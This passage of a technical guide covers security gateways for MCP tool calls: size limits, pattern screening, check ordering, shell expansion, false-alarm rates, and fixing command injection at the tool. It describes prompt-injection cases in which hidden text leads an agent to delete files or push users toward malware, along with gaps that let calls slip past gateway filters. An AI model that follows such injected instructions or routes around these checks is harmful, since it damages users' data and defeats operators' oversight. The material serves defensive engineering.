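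The official TypeScript software kit for MCP had a flaw of this kind. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-0621 Detail*, a specially written resource address could send a regular expression in versions up to 1.25.1 into catastrophic backtracking, making the server process stop responding. GitLab reports that the address arrives in a `resources/read` request and that the attack cuts off all of the server's clients. It affects only servers that use a particular kind of address template and accept requests from untrusted clients. A gateway that screened only tool calls would have missed this attack.

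### Leaving room for large files

One low size limit would block most oversized arguments, but it would also block legitimate calls to tools that need large ones, such as those that write or upload files. Locaria's *Limits* describes an MCP server that accepts requests of up to 10 MB. Its `upload_file` tool takes files in base64, an encoding that turns any data into plain text but makes it about a third larger, so the largest file it can accept is about 7 MB. Under Microsoft's limit of 1 MiB, the same encoding would leave room for a file of about 768 KiB, which is too little for many photographs.

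Separate limits for each tool work better. On Linux, a path normally can't exceed 4,096 bytes, so a limit of that size on the `path` argument of `read_file` would inconvenience almost nobody. The limit on file contents in `upload_file` can be much higher. A developer can set these limits in the schema with the `maxLength` keyword, though it counts characters, and one character can take up to four bytes.

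Uploads are harder to handle, because a 7 MB file exceeds the firewall's 64 KB inspection limit. AWS advises customers to write rules that allow only the large requests they need and block all others. For MCP, such a rule could allow a large body only when the header that repeats the tool's name contains `upload_file`. The server would then have to reject any call in which the tool names in the header and body differ, or an attacker could label another call as an upload. MCP defines an error code for this mismatch.

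For files over 7 MB, Locaria's server offers another tool that returns a web address where the client can upload the file directly. The tool call stays small, and neither the gateway nor its log has to handle the file. But the gateway can't inspect the file, so any check on its contents has to happen where it is stored or used.

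## How does a gateway screen tool calls for dangerous patterns?

In pattern screening, a gateway compares the text of a tool call with a list of dangerous patterns and refuses any call that matches. The gateway usually also runs simpler checks on the tool's name and the number of recent calls.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source set of controls for AI agents, is a good example because Microsoft has published a specification, a tutorial and source code for its gateway. The specification, the draft that sets the 1 MiB argument limit, is still at version 1.0, dated 28 July 2025. Microsoft's *NSA MCP Alignment* (2026), an internal assessment from May, relies on it. The software has kept changing and differs from the specification in places.

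### The order of the checks

Under the specification, the gateway checks the deny list first, then the allow list if the operator has set one, then whether the tool needs approval, and finally the rate limit. It stops at the first failed check.

Microsoft's specification requires only that the pattern check happen before the gateway forwards the call, and doesn't specify where in this sequence the check belongs. Microsoft's tutorial puts it third, as does the code in Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.4.0*, a Rust version of the toolkit. A separate proxy in the toolkit, described in Microsoft's *MCP Governance Policies*, checks patterns first.

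| Step | Specification | Tutorial and Rust code | Separate proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Denied tools | Denied tools | Argument patterns |
| 2 | Allowed tools | Allowed tools | Rate limit, if set |
| 3 | Approval | Argument patterns | Policy rules |
| 4 | Rate limit | Rate limit | |
| 5 | | Approval | |

When the pattern check comes before the rate limit, a call that fails the pattern check doesn't use up any of the agent's allowance, so someone who controls the agent can keep trying variations. Elsewhere, the specification requires every intercepted call to use one unit of the allowance, which would prevent this but conflicts with its order of checks. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, treats a sudden rise in refused calls as a strong sign of attempted injection and proposes handing the task to a person after repeated refusals.

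By default, the specification limits each agent to 100 calls in any five-minute period. The gateway stores the time of each accepted call, discards times more than 300 seconds old and accepts a new call only if fewer than 100 remain. A simpler limiter that reset its count every five minutes would allow 100 calls just before a reset and another 100 just after. The tutorial's version has no time window; the operator sets a total, and once the agent reaches it, the gateway refuses its calls until someone resets the count.

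A rate limit can stop an agent stuck in a loop or slow the copying of thousands of files, but it does not prevent an attack that needs only one call.

An empty allow list permits every tool that isn't on the deny list, so an administrator who removes the last tool from the allow list to cut off an agent's access instead expands it. This default is hard to reconcile with the specification's principle that unknown agents start with no access to tools.

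Another open-source gateway, agentgateway, also allows access by default when there are no rules (Learn Cloud Native, 2026). Any matching "deny" rule refuses the call, every "require" rule has to be true, and if there are "allow" rules, at least one has to match. Guan (2026) explains in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* that a deny rule doesn't refuse the call when the gateway can't evaluate it, for example because the message is too big to read in full, so operators should write checks that could fail this way as allow or require rules. Similarly, the example in Microsoft's proxy guide ends with a rule that refuses every tool whose name the earlier rules haven't matched.

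Approval may not involve a person, because the developer's approval function can decide by itself. The one in the tutorial refuses two tools by name and approves everything else, yet the gateway gives "Approved by human reviewer" as the reason for letting a call through. Anyone investigating an incident from the log could wrongly conclude that a person had reviewed the call.

### Finding out which tool a call names

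The gateway needs the tool's name for most of these checks. Model Context Protocol messages sent over HTTP repeat the tool's name in the `Mcp-Name` header and the operation in the `Mcp-Method` header. For the call that reads the March report, these headers contain `read_file` and `tools/call`.

But the tool name in the header might differ from the one in the body. Suppose the header names `read_file`, which is permitted, and the body names `delete_file`. A gateway that reads only the header would forward the call, and a server that reads only the body would then delete a file. MCP therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare the two names and reject the request with HTTP status 400 and error code -32020 if they differ or a required header is missing.

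Servers on older versions of the protocol don't make this comparison. The specification advises that gateways relying on the headers should refuse any request whose protocol version is too old or missing. That may be impractical for an organisation whose agents haven't all moved to the new version. The gateway can instead parse the request body itself, which it has to do anyway if it screens arguments.

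The arguments that clients copy into headers are of limited use for screening. In the specification's example, the client copies a database tool's region argument into the `Mcp-Param-Region` header but leaves the query in the body. A gateway could route the call using the header, but it would have to read the body to find out what the query does. The server's operator chooses which arguments to copy, so a gateway can't count on finding the one it needs in the headers.

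A gateway can introduce its own mismatch when it rewrites a call. Some gateways translate tool calls into ordinary web requests so that agents can use older services. Guan describes an earlier disclosure of an injection flaw in four such gateways, including agentgateway, that let an argument change parts of the web request outside its own field. In version 0.12.0, agentgateway began encoding values in the address and accepting only headers that the service had declared.

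### Running one pattern over four calls

One of the tutorial's examples is this regular expression:

```
;\s*(rm|del)\b
```

It matches a semicolon, then any amount of space (including none), then the word `rm` or `del`. These are the usual commands for deleting a file on Linux and Windows. Here is how the pattern handles four calls, assuming that the gateway allows all three tools:

| Tool | Argument | Match? | Result |
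|---|---|---|---|
| `count_lines` | `march.txt; rm old.txt` | Yes | Refused, correctly |
| `count_lines` | `march.txt` | No | Passed, correctly |
| `git_commit` | `Fix the build; rm unused files` | Yes | Refused, though harmless |
| `delete_file` | `/srv/reports/march.txt` | No | Passed, though harmful |

The first call would have deleted a file through the flawed version of `count_lines`, which passes its argument to a shell. Stopping it is useful, particularly if another company wrote the tool server and hasn't fixed the flaw yet.

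The third call saves a code change and a note describing it. The gateway blocks the call because the note contains a semicolon followed by `rm`, even though the tool stores the note as text and no shell interprets it.

In the fourth case, suppose the user asked only for a summary of the March report, and hidden text led the model to delete the report. The argument is an ordinary path, as `delete_file` expects. The pattern doesn't match because it describes one way of writing a deletion in a shell command, and this deletion doesn't use a shell.

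The toolkit also has five built-in patterns, all on by default. One matches US Social Security numbers and another payment card numbers. A third resembles the example above but covers four destructive commands. The other two match notations that make a shell run a command embedded in text.

One of these notations is a pair of backticks, which programmers also use to mark code in ordinary writing, so the gateway would refuse a commit message that mentions a tool's name in backticks. The card pattern matches any 16-digit number, so the gateway would also refuse calls that contain a 16-digit order number. An operator whose agents write documentation might want to turn off the backtick pattern, but the tutorial's switch turns off all five patterns at once.

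Microsoft's *OWASP MCP Top 10*, a self-assessment against a list of risks from the security organisation OWASP, describes a broader set of patterns that includes semicolons, pipes and `../`. In its example, the gateway refuses a search query containing a deletion command, even though a search tool has no obvious reason to pass its query to a shell. If the gateway refused every semicolon, it would also block a lot of ordinary English text. Since Microsoft's documents describe different lists, an operator should test the installed version with typical calls.

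The self-assessment's summary lists command injection as covered, but its ratings for each of the toolkit's five programming languages list it as only partly covered. The partial rating seems fairer, given how the example pattern handles the four calls.

### Refusing, cleaning or logging

When a pattern matches, a gateway can refuse the call, clean the value and forward the rest, or forward everything and log the match. The toolkit's specification offers these three options only for tool results, with refusal as the default. For arguments, the Rust code has a single switch for refusing calls, which is on by default. If the operator turns it off, the gateway can allow the call and return a cleaned copy of the arguments and a list of what it found. The developer's code then has to choose whether to forward the original arguments or the cleaned copy.

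Cleaning arguments is riskier than cleaning results. If a gateway replaces a password in a result with `[REDACTED]`, the model can usually still use the rest, but an interpreter that receives a cleaned argument acts on the altered value.

Suppose an agent has to delete an outdated file and writes the path `/srv/docs/drafts/../march.txt`, which leads to `/srv/docs/march.txt`. A gateway that cleans paths by removing `../` would forward a different path, `/srv/docs/drafts/march.txt`. If that file exists, the tool server deletes it and reports success. If the gateway refused the call instead, the model could receive an error and rewrite the path without `../`.

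Cleaning can also undermine approval, because if the gateway changes an argument after a person approves a call, the server carries out a call the person never saw. Podala Narasimha's design ties each approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments, so any change would require a new approval.

Logging matches without refusing the calls makes sense as a trial. An operator can run a new pattern on a week of normal calls, see which calls it would have refused, and adjust it before enforcing it. But logging a deletion or a payment doesn't undo it, so refusing is usually the better long-term choice when a pattern matches a call's arguments.

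### Deciding on structured arguments

JSON labels every value in a call, so a gateway can also apply a rule to one argument of one tool. Podala Narasimha proposes this for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. One tool in the design, `k8s_scale`, sets how many copies of a program should run. Setting the number to five may be routine, but setting it to zero shuts the program down. A rule can check whether this argument is zero, whereas a text pattern that looked for a zero would also match many harmless calls.

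The example policy also takes account of the namespace, a named section of a Kubernetes system. Suppose an agent is responsible for `prod-payments`, which serves customers, and `dev-payments`, which developers use for testing. The policy would handle its calls like this:

| Call | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read logs in `prod-payments` | Allow |
| Run 5 copies of a program in `prod-payments` | Ask a person |
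| Run 0 copies in `prod-payments` | Refuse |
| Run 5 copies in `prod-search` | Refuse, because the agent isn't responsible for it |
| Run 5 copies in `dev-payments` | Refuse, because no rule allows it |

The last refusal looks like an oversight, since agents can make such changes automatically in development elsewhere in the paper. The policy refuses anything its rules don't allow, so the missing rule causes only inconvenience. A missing entry in a list of dangerous patterns would let a harmful call through.

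The design repeats some of these rules at the Kubernetes API server, which handles every change to the system, so an agent that bypassed the gateway with a stolen credential still could not shut down a program. However, the API server policy as printed covers only accounts in the agents' own namespace. In the full design, separate tool servers make the changes under their own accounts, so an operator who copies the example has to add those accounts to the policy.

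Rules of this kind would handle the four earlier calls better. A gateway could apply the semicolon pattern only to arguments that reach a shell, which would let the commit note through, and it could require approval for every `delete_file` call. The toolkit's proxy already supports rules on named arguments, such as requiring a file path to start with a certain prefix. But these path rules still check only text, and the gateway can't follow links on the tool server's disk.

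They also help less when a single argument contains a whole program. The proxy guide's rule for database queries blocks any query containing the word DELETE, in capitals or not, so it would also block a harmless search for support tickets that mention the word. Rules can be more precise when a tool's arguments are narrower.

Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the design works, and acknowledges that a policy can't judge whether a permitted action is wise. A rule that checks one call at a time also doesn't detect harm spread over several. The agentgateway project (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a configuration file, queries a database for credentials and then contacts an outside address. A policy might permit each step, although together they could amount to theft.

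### Asking a model about each call

A gateway can also use a language model to check whether a call looks dangerous. Microsoft says its toolkit uses only regular expressions to detect prompt injection. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) combines a model with more conventional checks and measures the overhead of each.

Son built the gateway into the kernel, or core, of an experimental operating system called Anima OS. Agents run in a sandbox above the kernel and can't skip the check, which they might be able to do if it were part of their own software. However, six system calls that reach protected resources don't yet go through the gateway.

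Each tool call passes through six layers. The paper first appeared in April 2026, and these times come from the July revision:

| Layer | What it checks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Whether the call has the right form | 0.10 µs |
| Trust | Whether this class of agent may use the tool | 1.15 µs |
| Rate limit | Whether the agent has made too many calls | 0.02 µs |
| Patterns | Wording typical of prompt injection, and disguised text | 7.50 µs |
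| Model | Whether the action seems dangerous | 358 ms |
| Policy | Twelve rules about agents, tools and arguments | 1.83 µs |

Without the model, the checks and a log entry take 11.3 microseconds, which replaces the first version's estimate of 65.3. The model takes about 30,000 times as long as everything else, and the gateway already saves time by comparing the model's scores for two possible answers instead of having it write a reply. The model also handles only one call at a time, which limits the whole system to about 2.8 calls a second. If the model is unavailable, the gateway refuses every call.

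The delay probably matters little when an agent takes several seconds to choose each action, but it could be a serious problem for a company with hundreds of agents sharing one gateway.

Son tested the system on 101 tool calls, of which 37 were dangerous:

| Layers in use | Dangerous calls stopped (of 37) |
|---|---|
| All six | 30 |
| All except patterns | 31 |
| All except the model | 10 |
| All except patterns and the model | 9 |

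The model made by far the biggest difference, while the pattern layer contributed almost nothing. The full system also refused nine of the 64 harmless calls. Son's published scores imply that the other three configurations each refused nine too, so the remaining rules probably caused these mistakes.

The test is small, and Son both designed it and decided which calls were dangerous. The pattern layer also mainly matches prompt injection language, so the results don't show how well patterns for shell commands would work.

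The gateway refuses a call based on the model's assessment only when its confidence that the call is dangerous exceeds 90%. Between 70% and 90%, the gateway logs a warning and lets the call continue. In one case Son describes, the model wrongly classified a command as safe because it appeared only to rename files. The folder held a public website, and the new names would have hidden every page. The same command could be harmless in another folder, so screening it correctly would have required information about what the folder was for.

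## Why does pattern screening stop only some attacks?

A gateway compares its patterns with the text of a call before any interpreter acts on it. A shell or a file system may then turn that text into something else, using settings and files on the tool server's machine that the gateway can't see. Some harmful calls are also identical to harmless ones, so no pattern can separate them.

### Reading a command before the shell does

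Under POSIX, the standard for Unix-like operating systems (The Open Group, 2024), a shell reads its input, breaks it into words and operators (such as the semicolon) and groups these into commands. It then expands each word, replacing certain notations with other text, before it runs a program.

Expansion also has a fixed order. The shell fills in variable values and the output of embedded commands, splits the results into words, replaces file name patterns with the names of matching files, and finally removes quotation marks.

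Suppose an agent calls the flawed version of `count_lines`, which passes its argument to a shell, with the argument `$HOME/*.txt`. The variable `HOME` holds the path of the account's home folder, and the asterisk stands for any file name.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Argument at the gateway | `$HOME/*.txt` |
| Command at the shell | `wc -l $HOME/*.txt` |
| After filling in the variable | `wc -l /home/ana/*.txt` |
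| After matching file names | `wc -l /home/ana/april.txt /home/ana/march.txt` |

This call is harmless, but the gateway can't determine which files it concerns. That would require the value of `HOME` on the tool server and a list of the files in that folder, and either could change before the command runs.

Embedded commands are harder still to screen, because their output doesn't exist until they run. A gateway would have to execute part of the argument to find out the final text.

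The gateway could instead refuse any argument that contains shell notation. That works for a file name or an identifier, but not for a tool meant to run commands. *Aegis OS* (2026) examined 11,070 shell commands from 52 real sessions with coding agents. A gateway that accepted only simple commands would have refused the 4,318 (39%) that chained several commands together or contained a short program.

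The problem affects allow lists as well as lists of dangerous patterns. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, classified 470 security advisories about OpenClaw, an open-source agent. OpenClaw checked commands against an allow list by analysing their text. In February, the maintainers fixed three flaws in this check within three days, treating them as separate bugs.

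Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that the text of a command shows what the command will do. They conclude that matching text can't replace interpreting it. Even with a longer list, the check would still have to work out how the shell will read the command, or the software would have to start programs without a shell. Three flaws in one product are limited evidence for a general claim, but the order in which POSIX shells process commands supports it for any filter that reads the text before a shell does. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports a June survey by the security company Adversa AI in which only one agent's defences withstood every test.

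### Judging a path without the disk

The gateway has the same difficulty with paths because it can't detect symbolic links. `/srv/docs/latest.txt` may be an ordinary file on one server and a link to the payroll file on another, so a pattern will either block the ordinary file or allow access to the payroll file. A relative path such as `march.txt` is also incomplete until the server adds its working folder. Two JSON parsers can also read the same unusual message differently, so the gateway may check different text from what the server uses.

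Software with access to the disk can look up where a path leads, but this helps only if it does so before deciding whether the path is allowed. In an earlier set of 190 OpenClaw advisories, Suwansathit and colleagues found eight cases of path traversal in which OpenClaw checked that a path was inside the permitted folder before resolving the links in it.

### One character with several meanings

POSIX lists 15 characters that a user must quote if the shell is to treat them as ordinary text, and another 14 that may need it. The first group includes the space, the apostrophe and the semicolon, so almost every English sentence contains at least one. Whether such a character is dangerous depends on the tool that receives it:

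| Character | As an instruction | As ordinary content |
|---|---|---|
| `;` | Ends a shell command | Punctuation in an email |
| `*` | Stands for any file name in a shell | Multiplication in a formula |
| `#` | Starts a comment in a shell | A heading in a Markdown document |
| `%` | Stands for any text in some database searches | A percentage in a report |

An operator can write separate rules for each tool, but needs to know what the tool does with each argument. The schema rarely includes this information, and the tool's behavior can change. If a developer rewrites a search tool to use a command-line program, the same argument may reach a shell, while the gateway still screens it as an ordinary search query.

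In a tool that runs commands, a pipe is an instruction whether the model wrote it to complete the user's task or because of hidden text on a web page, and the character alone doesn't show which. The 39% figure suggests that a pipe is very weak evidence of an attack in coding work.

### Harmful calls made of ordinary text

Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday to delete the March report, and the agent calls `delete_file` with the path `/srv/reports/march.txt`. On Tuesday, after someone has restored the file, hidden text in an email leads the agent to make the same call. A filter that examines only the tool and its argument has to treat both calls the same way, whatever patterns it uses, so it either blocks the deletion the user wanted or allows the one they didn't.

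The same applies whenever a valid argument causes the harm, as in a call that scales a service to zero. Suwansathit and colleagues make the more general point that in prompt injection, the attacker influences the model before any policy applies, so the policy engine "sees a legitimate tool call".

A gateway can catch more attacks by also looking at other calls. *ChainWatch* (2026) applies a method from network security for finding attacks in sequences of events that seem innocent individually. It also notes that the published tests of three earlier defences for MCP, including one that uses patterns, covered single calls or single servers and contained no attacks spread over several steps.

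Reading the sequence of calls would help a gateway catch an agent that opens a payroll file and then emails someone outside the company, if that agent had never done so before. But an agent in the accounts department may do this every month. To tell an attack from routine work, the gateway would also have to know what the user had asked for, which the calls don't contain.

### Lists that leave something out

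MITRE's CWE catalogue of software flaws has had an entry for incomplete lists of forbidden inputs since 2006. According to that entry, *CWE-184*, developers often use such lists as a quick fix instead of correcting the underlying flaw, and the lists tend to cover only the best-known bad inputs.

One of the entry's examples is a web application that blocked addresses using two common protocols but not a third. Another is a program for generating text with language models, whose list left out the backslash, which Windows uses to separate folders, so an attacker could delete files on Windows machines. The developers may well have tested it on a system where a backslash has no special meaning in a path. MITRE notes the same problem with shells, since some characters are instructions in one shell and plain text in another.

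A gateway's pattern list that was complete when written can become incomplete when an operator installs another program on the tool server, because the program adds commands and options that the patterns may not cover.

Testing doesn't reliably reveal which attacks the patterns miss. MITRE warns that common attacks may fail against a product while minor variations succeed, so an operator who tests a gateway with a published collection of attacks may learn only that the patterns cover that collection.

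In two papers, researchers fixed gaps that testing had exposed and then reported how many attacks their systems blocked. The fixes were sensible, but the final scores don't show how the systems would handle attacks that their developers hadn't already seen. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a guard for coding agents at first failed to flag eight of 132 attack samples. Three were harmless because no shell ever interpreted them. The researchers added rules for the other five, and the guard then blocked all 132. In *Parallax* (2026), testing exposed files that the rules didn't protect. The researchers added rules for those files and 17 patterns for shell attacks, then reported that the system blocked 277 of 280 attacks.

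MITRE recommends lists of permitted inputs instead. These are safer for values with a simple form, such as a date or a customer number, but a burden when the argument is a whole command. *Aegis OS* estimates that a list of approved paths and command prefixes would still have interrupted the user for 28.5% of the tool calls in its sessions (8,016 of 28,087), compared with 53.3% if the user had been asked about every change.

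### Calls that never reach the gateway

Patterns at a gateway have no effect on a call that doesn't pass through it, such as one to a tool server on the agent's own machine. Some agents also run tools inside their own process. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, OpenClaw, for example, sends commands meant for the user's machine to a central component called a gateway, but reads files and fetches web pages without it. Path patterns added to that component would not catch a hostile file read.

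An attack may not need a tool call. Suwansathit and colleagues describe an OpenClaw add-on that claimed to provide financial data. Its instructions led the agent to tell the user to download and run a malicious program. Because the user would have run the program personally, the gateway would have had no tool call to inspect. An operator can close some routes around a gateway by restricting the tool server and the network, but those restrictions would not prevent this attack.

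### A thousand false alarms for ten attacks

Screening also flags harmless calls, and because attacks are rare, these can greatly outnumber the attacks it stops. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 calls a day, of which 10 are malicious. The gateway detects 95% of the malicious calls and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

| | Calls | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
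| Harmless | 99,990 | 1% | 999.9 |

There are about 1,009 alarms a day, and fewer than 10 of them are real. More generally, if *p* is the share of calls that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In this example, only 0.94% of alarms are real. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would add just one real alarm every two days, whereas lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove 900 false alarms every day. For half of the alarms to be real, the gateway could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless calls.

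The gateway is still of some use at these rates, since it flags nine or ten attacks a day. If a person spends one minute on each alarm, reviewing them takes almost 17 hours a day. If the gateway instead refuses flagged calls automatically, about 1,000 legitimate calls fail each day.

One failed call can hold up a whole task. If a task takes 50 calls and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured a similar effect with detectors trained to find prompt injection in tool results. One flagged 30.1% of harmless results, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

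### Measured rates

Published tests of pattern checks mostly give worse results than the 95% and 1% in this illustration. *MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence whose first stage is a set of pattern detectors for things such as shell commands, database queries and sensitive files. Together, the detectors caught 38.9% of attacks. Their published precision (the share of alarms that were real) implies that they flagged about 0.6% of harmless samples.

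The shell detector alone did much better on its own kind of attack, catching 96.8%, but its results imply a false-alarm rate of about 8%. That is higher than the rate for the stage that contains it, presumably because Xing and colleagues tested the two on different harmless samples. The harmless samples in the main test were tool descriptions rather than tool calls, so neither rate shows how often the patterns would interrupt an agent at work.

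In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own system, CASCADE, on 5,000 texts. Its rule engine, whose 93 patterns mostly target the wording of prompt injection, caught 61.1% of the malicious texts and flagged 6.1% of the harmless ones. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* also tested a simpler filter based on regular expressions, which stopped 50 of 120 attacks and flagged none of 120 harmless coding calls.

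Applied to the same 100,000 calls, these rates would give:

| Pattern check | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues, whole stage | 3.9 | About 640 |
| Xing and colleagues, shell detector | 9.7 | About 8,100 |
| Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 93 patterns | 6.1 | About 6,050 |
| *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* | 4.2 | 0 to 3,000 |

The last row has a range because 120 harmless calls are too few to establish that a filter never raises false alarms. The paper's 95% confidence interval extends to 3%, which would mean 3,000 false alarms a day. The result closest to the illustration comes from *Auditable Agents* (2026), which reports on a firewall that scans the arguments of calls before they run. The firewall blocked all 48 prepared attacks and flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. That false-alarm rate is probably the most useful of these figures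 because it comes from a fairly large number of actual tool calls, but 48 attacks chosen in advance are weak evidence of how well the firewall detects attacks.

False-alarm rates also change with the kind of text. CASCADE's full pipeline included a second set of rules, which flagged 6% of 747 harmless texts. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş put a standard phrase about a tool call in front of each text, the same rules flagged all of them. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, the detector that flagged 30.1% of harmless tool results flagged only 1.2% of emails. An operator therefore can't rely on a rate measured on ordinary prose and has to test the patterns on the company's own calls.

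A published false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as an alarm. CASCADE can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. Without its optional language model, its full pipeline had a false-alarm rate of 11.7% if referrals counted as alarms and 1.5% if only blocks did. The lower figure leaves out the work of reviewing referrals, which made up 68.5% of all texts.

### Stricter rules

The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), a free collection of patterns for web application firewalls, lets an operator choose how strict to be. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* describes four settings, each adding rules to those of the level below. Level 1 should hardly ever raise a false alarm. Level 4 detects almost every attack but also flags a lot of legitimate traffic.

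The project warns that correcting the false alarms at level 4 can take many weeks. Operators correct them by writing exceptions, which switch a rule off for certain addresses or arguments, and each exception leaves something unscreened. Operators who skip this work may get so many complaints that they turn the whole rule set off, which would leave them with less protection than level 1.

*Parallax* shows how stricter screening can block an agent's legitimate actions, although its checks aren't purely patterns. The default setting blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions. The strictest setting blocked the remaining three attacks, but it also blocked 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. Few companies would accept that error rate for everyday work, though it might suit an agent that can move large sums of money.

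### What screening does well

Screening is most useful against a flaw that is publicly known but not yet fixed. A maintainer has to write the fix and every operator has to install it, which can take weeks, and a company can't install it on a server that someone else owns. A gateway rule can protect all of the company's calls to that server within minutes. Xing and colleagues built their detectors so that an operator can update the patterns without interrupting service.

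A temporary rule can also be much more reliable than a general one, because the operator knows which argument is vulnerable. The flaw in the Framelink Figma server let a hostile `fileKey` reach a shell. Figma's keys consist of letters and digits, so a company could have refused any call to `get_figma_data` whose key contained anything else. This rule needs no list of dangerous characters and causes almost no false alarms. It would have blocked all shell injection through that argument in calls that passed through the gateway. However, people may put off installing the real fix because the rule works well.

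General patterns are useful against crude attacks. Many attackers copy well-known commands unchanged, and pattern lists tend to cover those commands. With prompt injection, the attacker may not choose the exact text of the argument. Most of the hostile instructions in the tests by Liu and colleagues left the model to write the command. A model will probably write the command in its usual form, which is the form a pattern is most likely to match. A more careful attacker can dictate the wording and, if the gateway is open source, study its patterns beforehand.

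Pattern matching is also fast. Son cites an earlier test in which the pattern layer of the Anima OS gateway, working alone, caught only roughly 13 of 50 adversarial prompts, but that layer takes a tiny fraction of the time the language model behind it needs. CASCADE's rule engine typically takes less than a millisecond per text, while its language model takes about 2.5 seconds. Even a filter that misses most attacks can therefore save work for a slower check, as long as the slower check examines whatever the filter lets through.

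MITRE advises using lists of forbidden inputs only to detect suspicious activity. This is sound advice for patterns that match legitimate calls more often, and as a warning against relying on any list alone. The OWASP Core Rule Set's *CRS Documentation* similarly presents its rules as general attack detection within a wider set of defences. But taken literally, MITRE's advice would mean logging a match and letting the call continue, which seems too lenient when a pattern matches an obvious attack and almost never matches legitimate calls to that tool.

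The gateway's log may be as useful as its ability to block calls, because it includes calls that matched no pattern. Podala Narasimha proposes logging every call with the decision and an identifier that links it to related events. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) studies a policy service that also logs the result of every rule and the version of the policy in force. An investigator can then tell whether a harmful call got through because no rule covered it or because someone had turned off the rule that would have caught it.

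A shared record also shows activity that no single server's log would reveal, such as one agent sending similar hostile values to five servers. When researchers disclose a new flaw, the operator can search months of past tool-call arguments for signs that someone had already exploited it.

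## What stops injection at the tool itself?

A developer can remove an injection flaw by changing the tool's own code, so that no filter has to recognise the attack. *Securing MCP in Production*, a 2026 InfoQ article about running MCP tool servers, proposes asking the same question about every kind of failure: "Where is the earliest trustworthy enforcement point?" An enforcement point is a place where software can refuse an action. For command injection, the article names the tool handler, which is the function that runs when a call arrives, and the automated checks that run before new code goes into use.

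The handler's developer can tell which arguments will reach a shell. A gateway can't reliably decide which arguments are safe because it lacks that information, even though it receives them first. Of about 30 vulnerabilities in MCP software from the first sixty days of 2026, InfoQ attributes 13 to unchecked input that reached a shell or a similar interpreter.

### Running a program without a shell

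The flawed version of `count_lines` joined a file name to `wc -l` and gave the result to a shell. The repair takes one line:

```
# Flawed: a shell interprets the whole string
run_in_shell("wc -l " + name)

# Repaired: the system starts wc directly
run(["wc", "-l", name])
```

In the repaired version, each item in the list reaches `wc` as one value. If the argument is `march.txt; date`, `wc` looks for a single file with that entire name and reports that no such file exists. The filename `march final.txt` now works too. According to Python's documentation, a program can safely pass any character this way, including shell metacharacters, so the developer doesn't need a list of dangerous ones.

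The list gives no protection if the program it starts is itself a shell, and *CWE 77*, a guide to command injection, warns against wrapping a command this way. Less obviously, Windows may run a batch file (a script of Windows commands) in a shell even when the developer hasn't asked for one. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a public vulnerability database, lists such a flaw in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, as CVE-2024-27980. It is simpler to avoid batch files in tools, but for a developer who has to start one with untrusted values, Python's documentation reverses the usual advice and suggests turning the shell on so that Python escapes the special characters.

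An automated check can keep the flaw from coming back. InfoQ prints rules for the code scanner Semgrep that block a build when a handler passes an argument to a shell. The JavaScript rule matches text joined inside the shell call, so it could miss a command that the developer assembled one line earlier. The Python rule flags any use of the standard `run` function with the shell turned on, however the developer built the command. The Python rule's approach is probably better, because few tools need a shell and a developer can justify each exception. InfoQ presents both rules as a starting point.

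### Marking where the options end

`wc` still treats a name that begins with a hyphen as an option. Published fixes often don't address this problem. OpenStack's *Use subprocess securely* replaces a shell command with the list `['ping', '-c', '1', myserver]`, but `ping` could still treat the value of `myserver` as an option. InfoQ's repaired example has the same problem.

Most command-line programs accept two hyphens as a marker that no more options follow:

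```
run(["wc", "-l", "--", name])
```

With the `--` marker, `wc` treats `--version` as the name of a file, which probably doesn't exist. The marker is part of The Open Group's POSIX guidelines for command-line programs. According to Bash Hackers' *End of Options*, all standard POSIX utilities should support it except `echo` and `test`. Other programs may not, so a developer should test each one by putting a harmless option after the marker. Even with the marker, `wc` reads from standard input instead of a file if the file name is a single hyphen.

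### Accepting only listed values

Suppose the developer extends the tool to count lines, words or bytes, with a new argument called `unit`. The handler can use the caller's text to look up an option without ever passing that text on:

```
options = {"lines": "-l", "words": "-w", "bytes": "-c"}
if unit not in options: refuse
run(["wc", options[unit], "--", name])
```

The caller chooses an entry, but the developer wrote the text that `wc` receives. A strict schema can express the same limit:

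```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "name": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 255},
    "unit": {"enum": ["lines", "words", "bytes"]}
  },
  "required": ["name", "unit"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The last line rejects any field the developer didn't declare. JSON Schema accepts extra fields by default, and few developers seem to change this. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) examined a sample of deployed tool schemas and found that all of them accepted undeclared fields. The tool server has to enforce the schema itself, since an attacker may send it requests without going through an agent.

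A list of allowed values doesn't work for free text such as an email's subject line, an example from MITRE's advice on command injection, which Radical Notion's *CWE 78* reproduces. For free text, the tool has to prevent injection by passing its arguments as a list, which keeps the text away from a shell.

### Letting the system refuse an escape

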